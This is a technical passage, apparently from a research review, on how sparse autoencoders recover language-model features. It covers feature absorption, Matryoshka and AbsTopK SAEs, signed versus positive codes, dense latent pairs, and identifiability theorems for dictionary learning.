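The test is also easy to pass, because a single firing without the parent can be enough. Each child candidate fired at least 325 times, so a latent that fired with its parent 99.7% of the time could still pass. The result does rule out a strict hierarchy among these latents that remains visible in the SAE's output.

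When Dorrell applied the same SAE to other text, violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. One parent latent responded to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French pages it fired so widely that ordinary grammar latents fired only alongside it. On OpenWebText, those grammar latents had almost always fired without it, in one case on 2,115 of 2,129 occasions. The new hierarchies therefore came from the change of text, and the SAE could not have absorbed them during training. Applying the SAE to the wrong layer had a similar effect, with 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6 and none at layer 7.

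### Absorbed latents look less dependent than the features

In the earlier example of Vienna and Austria, absorption hid the dependence between two features. It can even reverse the sign of the correlation. In the toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the parent and child features fired together four times as often as independence would predict, with a phi coefficient of 0.40. After full absorption, their latents never fired together, and phi was −0.11. The latents' directions also had a cosine of 0.71, although the features' directions were perpendicular.

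Low co-firing between latents is therefore poor evidence that the features are independent, especially if the latents point in similar directions. Counting co-firing over longer stretches of text should reduce the problem. A dog latent that does not fire on "labrador" may fire on "puppy" a few words later, so the 256-token blocks that Li and colleagues used would still link it to the labrador latent. But the theorems are about which features are active on the same token, and block counts do not show that.

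A better check measures the parent feature without relying on its latent. Chanin and colleagues suggest comparing how much each active latent contributes along the direction of a trained classifier. This would also detect partial absorption and would work in every layer, but it would not prove that the model uses the information. They also note that absorption leaves an asymmetry in the SAE, where the child's decoder direction contains some of the parent, while the parent's encoder weights contain a negative amount of the child. Researchers might be able to use this pattern to find hierarchies, although it could have other causes.

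### What the remedies recover

Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective so that each nested group of latents has to reconstruct the activation on its own. Bussmann and colleagues trained them on Gemma-2-2B with groups containing the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and a final group containing all 65,536.

Suppose the dog latent belongs to the smallest group and the labrador latent only to a larger one. On a labrador token, the smallest group has a squared error of 1 if the dog latent fires, because the labrador part is missing, and 2 if absorption stops it from firing. Absorption therefore increases the total loss unless the sparsity penalty is very strong. This protection against absorption disappears if both latents belong to exactly the same groups.

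With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. On average, it needed one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. But the rate of 0.05 does not include partial absorption, so some parent latents may still fire too weakly.

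*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on a synthetic tree of 20 features in which parents were perpendicular to children but siblings could overlap. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents but preserved the relations between siblings. Matryoshka SAEs kept parents and children apart but gave siblings directions that pointed away from each other.

Hedging could explain this. When a parent latent has to reconstruct activations without its children's latents, it has the lowest error if it includes some of the children's average direction. The children's latents then have to correct for that average. If exactly one of three equally common, perpendicular children is always present, the corrected directions have a cosine of −0.5 with each other instead of 0. A Matryoshka SAE may therefore detect the parent reliably but misrepresent the children's directions.

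Costa and colleagues proposed a different encoder, which picks latents one at a time by matching pursuit. On the synthetic tree, it recovered both the hierarchy and the relations between siblings, as long as the siblings did not overlap too much. They tested it mainly on image and image-text models and reported only preliminary results for language.

The encoder alone does not prevent absorption. If the dictionary contains a₁ and the merged atom m, matching pursuit selects m on a labrador token and finishes in one step, so its success on the tree must also depend on which atoms it learns. Matching pursuit did much worse than Matryoshka SAEs in the larger benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The small tree has far less interference between unrelated features, so the benchmark is probably the better guide to language models.

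Another approach to reducing absorption is to penalize inconsistency across samples during training. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to sparsity objectives that treat each sample separately, and reports that this penalty reduces absorption without worsening reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises a separate problem, which is that nested training does not guarantee that the same useful latents reappear in another run or at another sparsity level.

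## Are the signs of feature activations random?

Random signs make interference cancel in the recovery proofs, and they would also remove the benefit of absorption in the labrador example. ReLU and TopK SAEs never output negative coefficients, so evidence about the signs of a language model's features has to come from SAEs that allow both signs, or from the traces that two-sided features would leave in ReLU and TopK SAEs.

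### Why SAE codes are positive

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, trace the restriction to a ban on negative coefficients in the underlying optimization problem. They start with the classical problem of finding a code that balances reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty, and take one step of proximal gradient descent from a code of zeros. This step scores every atom by its inner product with the activation, then applies a function that depends on the penalty. An ℓ1 penalty with a ban on negative coefficients gives a ReLU with a threshold. A limit of k non-zero coefficients with the same ban gives TopK. Without the ban, the limit of k gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs.

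Sparse codes therefore don't have to be positive, but prohibiting negative values is still common. For example, the SAEs that Luo and colleagues trained in 2026 apply a ReLU before selecting the largest scores in a batch.

A feature is two-sided if its coefficient can be positive or negative. An ordinary SAE needs two opposed latents to represent both sides.

Two contrasting concepts can be separate features with positive coefficients rather than one feature whose coefficient takes both signs. Suppose the features for "man" and "woman" have perpendicular atoms, a_m and a_w, and only positive coefficients. Replacing a man with a woman changes the activation by a_w − a_m. Word arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen would still work, and adding this difference could still steer the model. If gender were one feature with both signs, the directions for "man" and "woman" would have a cosine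 of −1 instead of 0.

### SAEs that allow negative codes

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models with up to 4 billion parameters. (JumpReLU sets scores below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.) AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. In pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used "man" or "woman", one AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

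They also used latents to make models refuse harmful requests. For one layer of Qwen3-4B, this raised the score on a safety test from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK. AbsTopK also lowered the model's exam scores slightly less than TopK did.

The AbsTopK SAE's better reconstruction is weak evidence for two-sided features. With the same number of latents as a TopK SAE, it has twice as many directions available, so a fairer comparison would give the TopK SAE twice as many latents. The two sides of a signed latent can also represent unrelated concepts, and one well-chosen example does not show how often the two sides form a natural contrast.

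Even a two-sided feature need not have random signs. In a text about one woman, a gender feature would keep the same sign for many tokens, and that sign would not be independent of the features for names and pronouns.

### Dense latents in opposed pairs

The best evidence for two-sided directions comes from SAEs that allow only positive codes. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Sun et al. paired each latent with every other latent, multiplied the cosine between the pair's encoder weights by the cosine between their decoder directions, and recorded the latent's highest product. Two exactly opposed latents score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Duplicates would also score 1, but Sun et al. checked that the high scores came from opposed pairs.

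Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The score rose with the firing rate in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

These directions don't seem to be artefacts of SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations of one Gemma layer and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect.

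Only about 105 of the 16,384 latents at that layer are dense, but each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they contribute at least ten active latents to the average token.

The signs depended on the text in those pairs that Sun and colleagues could interpret. Some directions track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, so the token's position largely determines the sign. In other pairs, one latent stays active for a long stretch of text, and the other often replaces it when the topic changes. One such pair separated facts about a casino from the casino's search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

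Steering towards one latent of such a pair moved the model's output towards the concept the latent had accompanied in that document. A language model compared the outputs with examples of what activates each latent. For the pairs that responded best, it rated 2% to 5% of comparisons unclear when the examples came from the same document, and 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. A sign could therefore be predictable within each document but look random across documents. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and caution that dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions.

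### What an opposed pair says about the sign

An opposed pair doesn't prove that the underlying coefficient takes both signs. Dorrell studied the simplest case, in which the data are a single number x that varies from token to token. The SAE can use any number of non-negative latents and a constant b. An optimal solution never needs more than two latents, and if it uses two, they point in opposite directions. In a numerical test, a trained SAE with ten available latents used only two.

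If the L1 penalty is small, the SAE reconstructs x almost exactly, and the total latent activity on a token is about |x − b|. The constant b that minimizes the average L1 penalty is therefore the median of x. If x is at its lowest value on more than half of the tokens, that value is the median, and one latent is enough because all other values lie above it. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two opposed latents.

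Suppose a feature is absent on 40% of tokens and its strength is spread evenly between 1 and 3 on the rest. Its median strength across all tokens is 1.33. One latent fires when the strength is above 1.33 and the other when it is below, so the second latent fires most strongly when the feature is absent. The SAE has learned an opposed pair for a feature that never has a negative coefficient. For dense features, the sign therefore depends on which value is treated as zero.

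The same argument provides a test of whether rare features have random signs. If a feature is zero on 98% of tokens, positive on 1% and negative on 1%, its median is zero, so it also needs two opposed latents. These would fire equally often, so training should be as likely to learn one as the other. If random signs were common, many rare latents should therefore have opposed partners. Sun and colleagues found that rarer latents tend to have lower scores, which suggests that most rare features are one-sided. The test isn't conclusive, because Dorrell's result covers a single variable in isolation, and an SAE with too few latents might represent only one side of a feature.

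### The comparison on Pythia-160M

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* compares TopK and AbsTopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, with 40 active per token, and was trained on 512 million tokens. To measure stability, the researchers trained SAEs with different seeds and matched their latents by absolute cosine similarity, so a latent could match one pointing the opposite way. Support overlap is the number of matched latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one.

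| Measure | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between matched atoms | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| Support overlap | 0.398 | 0.631 |
| Relative difference between codes | 0.492 | 0.212 |
| Mean squared reconstruction error | 0.166 | 0.177 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs share roughly 23 of their 40 active latents on a token, compared with about 31 for AbsTopK. Allowing negative codes made the set of active latents considerably more reproducible. This may be because a TopK SAE needs two latents to represent each two-sided direction, and different seeds may assign two latents to different directions.

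However, switching from TopK to AbsTopK raised the reconstruction error on Pythia by about 7%, which counts against random signs. The same researchers ran both methods on synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. They drew Gaussian coefficients and kept the 40 largest in magnitude, so the signs were random. On these data, the switch lowered the reconstruction error from 0.447 to 0.318 and raised the average cosine between seeds from 0.606 to 0.935. If Pythia's features had random signs, we would expect the switch to improve reconstruction there too.

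AbsTopK has a disadvantage if features are one-sided. A TopK SAE keeps only the largest scores, so a latent can have a very negative score when its feature is absent. In an AbsTopK SAE, a very negative score turns the latent on, so the encoder has to keep the scores of absent features near zero.

The inference depends on the training method, because Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK reconstructed better, including on the smaller Pythia-70M. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that training differences might explain the disagreement. Together, the results fit a mixture of a few frequent two-sided directions and many rare one-sided features.

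### How positive codes can make recovery easier

If a researcher knows that all coefficients are positive, the recovery method can use that knowledge. A rival code can then only add a positive amount of an inactive atom a_j, so Fuchs's condition becomes one-sided:

w_j · 1 < 1 for every inactive atom j.

Here w_j again contains the coefficients of the linear combination of active atoms that best approximates a_j, and 1 is a vector of ones. A large negative value of w_j · 1 no longer causes failure. With a random dictionary, positive and negative values are equally likely, which halves the earlier union bound on the failure probability.

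The one-sided condition also makes opposed atoms, a and −a, harmless. If a is active and coefficients can't be negative, the inactive atom −a has w_j · 1 = −1, which easily satisfies the condition. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes opposed atoms as a barrier to applying dictionary learning theory, because their absolute cosine is 1. They are a barrier when the code can have either sign, since 3 units of a and −3 units of −a then give the same activation with the same ℓ1 norm.

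In some dictionaries, non-negativity alone determines the code. Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky (2008), in *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique*, consider dictionaries for which some vector h has a positive inner product with every atom. They prove that if an activation has a sufficiently sparse non-negative code, it has no other non-negative code, sparse or dense. For any non-negative code z of an activation x,

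h · x = Σ_k (h · a_k) z_k.

The left-hand side is fixed, so every non-negative code has the same weighted ℓ1 norm. So if the sparse code uniquely minimises that norm, it is the only non-negative code. How sparse it must be depends on a form of coherence. The journal version, *On the Uniqueness of Nonnegative Sparse Solutions to Underdetermined Systems of Equations* (2008), improves this coherence by transforming the dictionary.

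A language model's dictionary probably does not satisfy the condition on h, which requires all atoms to lie on one side of a plane through the origin. This is practically impossible for 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. A single pair of exactly opposed atoms also rules it out, because we could add equal amounts of both without changing the activation. If the condition fails, we still need to minimise the ℓ1 norm. *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations* (2013) also studies a model in which some coefficients must be non-negative and others can have either sign, which would suit a mixture of one-sided and two-sided features.

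### Thresholds for positive and signed codes

*Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009) describes how much non-negativity helps for a typical support. The non-negative codes whose coefficients add up to 1 form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. Each support corresponds to one face of the simplex, and the dictionary projects the simplex from K dimensions to d. If a support's face is still on the surface after the projection, recovery succeeds for every positive code with that support. The share of supports that non-negative recovery can handle is therefore the share of faces that stay on the surface.

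Signed codes correspond to a cross-polytope, the higher-dimensional version of an octahedron, which has one face for each combination of a support and a sign pattern. A typical-case guarantee for signed codes therefore averages over both supports and signs. For positive codes the signs are already known, so the guarantee averages only over supports and still needs them to be random.

For Gaussian dictionaries in high dimensions, nearly all faces survive up to a sharp threshold in S, and almost none survive above it. The threshold is always higher for positive codes than for signed ones. In the running example (d = 768, K = 4,096), it is about 240 active atoms for positive codes and about 180 for signed codes. The signed threshold is higher than the 130 given by Tropp and colleagues' rule, which requires 99% success and comes from a more structured matrix.

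The advantage shrinks in larger dictionaries. With 100 atoms per dimension, the thresholds at d = 768 are about 95 with the positivity constraint and 82 without it. The advantage also depends on using the constraint, because with a random dictionary, positive and signed codes are equally hard to recover by ordinary basis pursuit.

Recovering every positive code, instead of nearly every one, costs surprisingly little. For Gaussian matrices with many atoms per dimension, *Average Case Recovery Analysis of Tomographic Compressive Sensing* (2012) gives approximate limits of

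S/d ≈ 1/(2e ln(K/d)) for all codes, and

S/d ≈ 1/(2 ln(K/d)) for nearly all codes.

The ratio between them is e, or about 2.7.

Donoho and Tanner also solved nearly 3 million recovery problems with eight other kinds of random matrices. The thresholds looked the same as for Gaussian matrices, with small differences that shrank as the problems grew. One kind of matrix contained only zeros and ones, so any two columns had a cosine of about 0.5. So a direction shared by all atoms doesn't by itself prevent recovery, even if the code is positive. But the matrices were random and the supports were uniformly random, whereas a language model learns its dictionary from text in which related features occur together. An SAE's one-pass encoder also doesn't solve the optimisation problem that these thresholds apply to.

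### When positive codes make recovery fail

Suppose ten active atoms belong to the same topic and have a cosine of 0.2 with each other. An inactive atom a_j points along their mean, as a general feature for the topic might. The squared length of the sum of the ten atoms is

10 × 1 + 90 × 0.2 = 28,

so the sum has a length of 5.29, and a_j is the sum divided by 5.29. Its cosine with each active atom is (1 + 9 × 0.2)/5.29 = 0.53. Each entry of w_j is 1/5.29 = 0.189, and if all ten coefficients are positive,

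w_j · 1 = 10/5.29 = 1.89.

Each unit of a_j in the code replaces 1.89 units of the active atoms. Because a_j is an exact combination of those atoms, recovery fails whatever the magnitudes of their coefficients. If all ten coefficients equal 1, the true code has a total of 10, but 5.29 units of a_j alone produce the same activation. Basis pursuit therefore replaces ten specific features with one general feature. Requiring non-negative codes does not help, because the code that uses only a_j is also non-negative.

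If the signs are random, w_j · sign(z_I) is 0.189 times the sum of the ten signs. This sum is always even, so its absolute value must be at least 6 for the product to reach 1. At least eight of the ten signs must then agree. There are 45 ways to have eight positive signs, 10 ways to have nine and 1 way to have ten, and the same numbers for negative signs. The failure probability is therefore

2 × (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 112/1,024,

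or about 11%.

A bias toward positive signs can make recovery fail even when some signs are negative. If each sign is independently positive with a probability of 70%, recovery fails in 38% of draws. At 90%, it fails in 93%.

The failure also requires the inactive atom to be more similar to the active atoms than they are to each other. An inactive atom whose cosine with each active atom is 0.2, like any other member of the topic, has w_j · 1 = 2/2.8 = 0.71, which satisfies the condition. The limit is a cosine of 0.28. At 0.3, w_j · 1 is 1.07, and the non-negative lasso can't recover the exact support even without noise. With random signs, the same atom would violate Fuchs's condition only if all ten signs agreed, which has a probability of 1 in 512.

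If supports were random, this example would be irrelevant, because with 20 of 4,096 atoms active, a given set of ten would be active together in about 5 of 10²⁵ draws. In text about a single topic, the same ten could be active together often. Positive signs are therefore a much bigger problem if features that are active together also point in similar directions.

### The shared offset

Positive codes also give activations a non-zero average, which the constant term in an SAE's decoder can represent. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a constant is equivalent to an extra atom whose coefficient is always 1.

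Subtracting the average activation removes the offset on average, but it makes sparse codes dense, because the coefficient of an absent feature becomes minus its average instead of zero. For example, a feature that fires on 10% of tokens with strength 10 has an average of 1, so after subtraction its coefficient is 9 when it fires and −1 on all other tokens. Subtracting the median, which is zero here, would leave the code sparse. Dorrell shows that in a sufficiently wide dictionary with a small L1 penalty, the best constant to subtract is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations. The SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* start training with their constant at this point.

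Subtracting a constant cannot remove an offset that changes from token to token. If features fire independently with equal strength, the variation that remains after subtracting the average is about the same as with random signs. Features that fire together leave more variation. In the earlier example with 256 topics, atoms from the same topic have a cosine of 0.3, so each has a component of about 0.55 along their topic's shared direction. If ten of them fire with strength 1, these components add up to 5.5, compared with typically 1.7 if the signs were random. Each topic is rarely active, so its average contribution over all tokens is only about 0.04, and subtracting the average leaves almost the whole offset.

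Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents that point along the same line as the decoder's constant offset. These latents could adjust the size of the offset for each token.

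## Which guarantees survive, and do language models meet their conditions?

Language-model features fire at unequal rates, fire together, form hierarchies and seem to have mostly positive coefficients. Ruetz and Schnass's theorems allow unequal rates but still assume that features fire independently. Other theorems replace the assumption of random codes with conditions on the data, such as which combinations of features occur, how often two features coincide, or how many are active at once.

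### How varied the supports must be

When the dictionary is unknown, the danger is a rival dictionary that represents every activation just as sparsely. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, rule this out without assuming anything about signs. They require only that different S-sparse codes always give different activations under the true dictionary. Their proof compares subspaces:

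1. Take S linearly independent activations with the same support. They span the same S-dimensional subspace as the S active atoms.
2. The rival dictionary may give these activations different supports. But it has only finitely many supports to offer, so if the data contain enough activations of this kind, some S of them must share a support in the rival dictionary too.
3. The rival's S atoms then span the same subspace as the true ones.
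4. If this holds for every possible support, the subspaces match one for one, and their intersections reveal the individual atoms.

The theorem covers positive codes, since S + 1 activations per support are enough when the coefficients are random numbers between 0 and 1. But it requires every support to occur. With K = 4,096 atoms and S = 20, there are about 7 × 10⁵³ supports, so this takes about 1.5 × 10⁵⁵ activations. No text corpus could provide that many, and many of the combinations can't occur in text anyway.

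Far fewer supports can be enough. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) requires that, for each atom, the supports containing it have no other atom in common. For example, if 4,096 atoms are arranged in a 64 × 64 grid and each row and each column is a support, every atom lies in one row and one column, which meet only there, so these 128 supports satisfy this condition. The theorem also holds with noisy data. But each support must still occur an astronomical number of times, because the proof must account for every support that another dictionary might use.

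Their theorem also requires less of the dictionary, since it needs linear independence only within the union of any two supports that occur. For example, suppose a dictionary has five perpendicular atoms a₁ to a₅ and a sixth that points along a₁ + a₃ + a₅. No uniform guarantee can hold at S = 2, because a₁ + a₃ is also a combination of the sixth atom and a₅. But if the six atoms are arranged in order around a circle and only neighbours fire together, atoms 1 and 3 never produce this ambiguous activation, and the theorem applies.

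The guarantee weakens if an SAE has too many latents. Suppose the supports are all runs of 20 neighbours in a circle of 4,096 atoms. With 100 surplus latents, the theorem guarantees recovery of only 2,196 atoms, and with more than 215 it guarantees nothing. Researchers don't know the true number of features, so they can't expect to choose the width that accurately.

The theorem allows unequal firing rates because it can use any suitable selection of the supports in the data. A strict hierarchy is a problem because every support that contains the labrador feature also contains the dog feature, so those supports never single out the labrador atom. A feature for English text that fires on every token would cause the same problem for all the other atoms. A better proof would not remove this ambiguity, because sparsity alone does not determine a child feature's direction in a strict hierarchy.

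### Isometry on the supports that occur

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* turns the requirement on unions of supports into something researchers can measure. Draw two tokens independently and combine their supports. For every code z on the combined support, the dictionary must approximately preserve length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

The union matters because if two different codes, one on each support, gave the same activation, their difference would be a non-zero code on the union that D maps to zero. A δ below 1 makes that impossible.

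The classical version, the restricted isometry property, requires this of every set of 2S atoms. For K = 4,096 and S = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets, whereas 512 million activations form only about 10¹⁷ pairs. A condition restricted to pairs that occur can be estimated from a sample, but its guarantee covers only data from the same distribution.

The theorem adds two conditions on the codes, richness and diversity. Richness requires that, for every atom, two independent tokens have some chance of sharing that atom and no others. For every pair of atoms, there must also be some chance that one token contains the first, the other contains the second, and the two tokens share no atoms. Diversity requires the coefficients on each support to vary freely enough to fill a region of positive volume. Two features whose strengths always have the same ratio would violate it. The researchers strengthened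 the diversity condition to close a gap they found in the proof while formalising it in the proof checker Lean.

Features that fire independently easily satisfy richness, even at very unequal rates. In the running example with Zipf rates, two tokens that share a given rare atom share no other atom about 24% of the time. A strict hierarchy makes that chance zero for a child feature, because two tokens with the labrador feature always share the dog feature too. An occasional labrador token without the dog feature would technically satisfy the condition, but the theorem's error bounds depend on the data distribution and might then be very loose.

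An SAE can satisfy richness even if the language model's features do not. After full absorption, the dog latent is off whenever the labrador latent is on, so two labrador tokens may share only the labrador latent. The theorem guarantees that the dictionaries and codes of two trained SAEs nearly agree if both SAEs reconstruct the activations well and satisfy its conditions. It could therefore guarantee that every training run finds the same absorbed dictionary. The researchers do not claim that SAEs that agree have found the true features.

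One estimate of how well the isometry condition holds uses the 80 latents with the largest scores on a token, twice the usual 40. It sums the squared cosines between each latent's atom and the other 79, then averages the 80 sums. Random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.10. SAEs on Pythia-160M gave 0.183, and adding this measure to the training loss as a penalty lowered it to 0.114. That is close to the random value, but the average can be low even when two atoms are nearly parallel. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 would add only 0.025 to the average, yet it would make the isometry constant δ at least 0.99.

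The next table shows how the penalty affected stability. It also includes an encoder that refines its code in five steps instead of a single pass. All the SAEs allow negative coefficients, and those without a penalty are the AbsTopK SAEs from the earlier comparison with TopK. The researchers computed support overlap between seeds both for the SAEs' own encoders and for orthogonal matching pursuit with the learned dictionaries.

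| Data | Training | Overlap, own encoder | Overlap, matching pursuit | Cosine between matched atoms | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random atoms | No penalty | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 | 0.318 |
| Synthetic, random atoms | Penalty | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 | 0.318 |
| Synthetic, random atoms | Penalty and five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-160M | No penalty | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
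| Pythia-160M | Penalty | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| Pythia-160M | Penalty and five-step encoder | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On Pythia, the penalty made the supports found by matching pursuit more reproducible, as the theory suggests, but it made those found by the SAE's own encoder less reproducible. On DINOv2, an image model, it made both more reproducible, with the overlap for the SAE's encoder rising from 0.524 to 0.585.

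The five-step encoder gave almost perfect agreement on the synthetic data. When the synthetic atoms were clustered instead of spread out at random, the overlap was still 0.873. On Pythia it achieved the best reconstruction, but its supports and atoms were less stable than those of an ordinary TopK SAE. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Many dictionaries may also fit Pythia's activations about equally well, and a more flexible encoder may be able to exploit more of them.

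Neither result contradicts the theorem, which guarantees agreement only as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The activations were scaled to length one, so an error of 0.148 leaves about 15% of their squared length unexplained.

### A limit on co-occurrence

Chen and colleagues' identifiability theorem fits language models in several ways. It assumes non-negative codes, allows more atoms than dimensions, and does not require anyone to know the number of features. It has four main conditions:

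- The number of active features S stays bounded as K grows.
- Each feature has a substantial average strength when it is active.
- The cosines between different atoms shrink towards zero as K grows.
- For any two features i and j, the share of i's activations that also contain j is far below 1/√K.

Any other dictionary that explains the data and meets these conditions must then contain approximately the same atoms, or split some of them into several atoms that combine to form the original. The theorem therefore allows for SAEs that split one feature across several latents.

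To test the last condition, Chen and colleagues generated data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time, and trained SAEs with 2,048 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent matched it with a cosine above 0.946. The share of recovered features fell sharply as the largest co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 0.06. Random supports give an expected co-occurrence of only 0.008, so recovery held up at several times that level. But the test used only one number of features, K = 256, so it can't show that the threshold falls as 1/√K in larger dictionaries.

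For K = 16,384, the limit is 1/128, or 0.0078. The labrador feature never fires without the dog feature, so that pair has a co-occurrence of 1, which is 128 times the limit. Two features with no direct link can also break the condition if they share a topic. In the earlier sports example, two such features each fired on 2% of tokens about sport, which gives a co-occurrence of 0.02.

Even independent features can violate the condition. If a feature fires on 10% of tokens regardless of what else is active, it also fires on 10% of the tokens where any other feature is active, which is 13 times the limit. Sun and colleagues found 105 latents that fire at least this often in an SAE of this size.

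In a TopK SAE, simple counting shows that frequent latents must exceed the limit. Suppose that latent j fires on a share p_j of tokens, and that k latents are active on each token. If we average j's co-occurrence with the other latents, weighting each by how often it fires, we get

p_j(k − 1)/(k − p_j),

which is almost exactly p_j. At least one latent must therefore have j as a companion about that often, however the latents depend on each other. Any latent that fires on much more than 0.8% of tokens breaks the condition. If the rates followed Ayonrinde's fit with 50 active latents, about 820 of the 16,384 latents would fire more often than that, and they would produce 61% of all firings.

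The condition on cosines is harder to check because we can observe only the latents' directions, not the features'. Zhang and Wang found pairs of latents with cosines above 0.7, but the latents in a pair may be copies of one feature. Miller and colleagues measured overlap by summing squared cosines over many pairs, whereas the theorem limits the largest cosine between any two features.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a particular training method finds the features, which most identifiability theorems leave open. The method adjusts each latent's bias so that it fires at a chosen rate p. The theorem assumes random Gaussian atoms and requires roughly

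K · (1/p)^(1/h²)

latents. Here each code has length one, and h is a strength that the feature reaches in a non-negligible share of its activations. If S features are equally strong, 1/h² equals S. With S = 3 and p = 1%, this comes to a million latents per feature, and with S = 20 it is 10⁴⁰. In some of their simulations, fewer than three latents per feature were enough. They attribute the gap to a simplification in the proof, which treats the latents as if they trained independently. In a real SAE, once one latent has learned a feature, the others have less reason to learn it again.

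The training theorem also requires features to fire at broadly similar rates. In a simulation where half the features were rarer than the rest, the basic method recovered far fewer features once the rare ones fired less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. A version with several groups of latents, each with its own target rate, still learned a good portion of the features when this ratio was below 0.1. In the running example with Zipf rates, the rarest feature fires less than 0.002 times as often as the most frequent one.

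### Guarantees for one active feature at a time

Two theories of SAEs avoid co-occurrence by assuming that features are so rare that two hardly ever fire together. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), SAEs generally can't recover all the features unless the features are extremely sparse. The paper analyses an SAE with no biases or L1 penalty, whose encoder and decoder share weights. It assumes that features fire independently and that no two atoms have a positive cosine. As the firing rate goes to zero, the best SAE recovers every feature, and this solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features.

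If only a₁ is active and the encoder uses the true atoms as weights, latent 1 gets a positive score and every other latent gets a score of zero or less, which the ReLU removes. This separation can fail when several features are active. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, two features with opposed atoms have strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, and the SAE outputs 0.2 for the first and zero for the second. No other method could do better from this activation alone, because the language model would produce exactly the same one for a single feature with strength 0.2.

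Language models are far from this level of sparsity. If an average of 20 features fired independently at equal rates, only about 4 activations in 100 million would contain fewer than two features. The condition on cosines is also impossible to satisfy in the running example, because a space of d dimensions can hold at most 2d directions with no positive cosine between any two, which is 1,536 for d = 768. The synthetic test by Cui and colleagues was outside the theorem's scope too, because it had 200 features in 20 dimensions. It still showed the predicted trend, with fewer features activating the same latent on average as the features became sparser.

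Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the SAE's loss with a simpler one that considers only activations with a single active feature. If each feature fires at a rate of at most p, and p ≤ 1/K, they bound the difference between the two losses by

K²p²C,

where C is the largest possible squared reconstruction error. At p = 1/K, where an average of one feature is active, the bound equals C and is uninformative. It becomes useful only when most activations contain no features at all.

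The bound also requires features to fire nearly independently. If two features always fire together at rate p, the simpler loss leaves out every activation that contains them, and the two losses can differ by pC, which exceeds K²p²C when p < 1/K². The simpler loss also gives no weight to a child feature in a strict hierarchy, because the child never fires alone.

Tang and colleagues nevertheless use this framework to explain absorption. They show that if an encoder can have a latent that responds to all breeds of dog, it can also have one that misses a breed, with a separate latent for that breed. This establishes that absorption is possible. Training favors it because of the sparsity penalty, as in the labrador example.

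Their benchmark is more informative about what happens outside the theory's limits. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, and each feature fires 1% of the time, ten times the 1/K that the theory allows. They trained SAEs with 16,000 latents and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine with the best-matching latent exceeded 0.95. A TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features. A ReLU SAE recovered none, and its average best match was 0.205, hardly better than the 0.15 or so expected from random directions. The theory's condition failed equally for both, so it could not predict which SAE would work. The benchmark is fairly easy in one respect, since it has only 1.3 features per dimension.

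### When the pattern of supports is known

Dependence between features can help as well as hurt, because it reduces the number of supports that a recovery method has to consider. For a random Gaussian dictionary, the number of dimensions needed to keep a family of supports well conditioned is of order

S + ln(number of supports).

With 4,096 atoms, 20 of them active, the natural logarithm of the number of possible supports is 124 if any support can occur. If the atoms instead form 1,024 blocks of four that switch on and off together, five blocks are active and the logarithm falls to 30. If the atoms form a binary tree in which no atom can fire without its parent, at most 6.6 billion supports are possible and the logarithm is at most 23. Ignoring constants, the required dimension is the number of active atoms plus this logarithm, so it falls from 144 to about 50 for the blocks and 43 for the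 tree.

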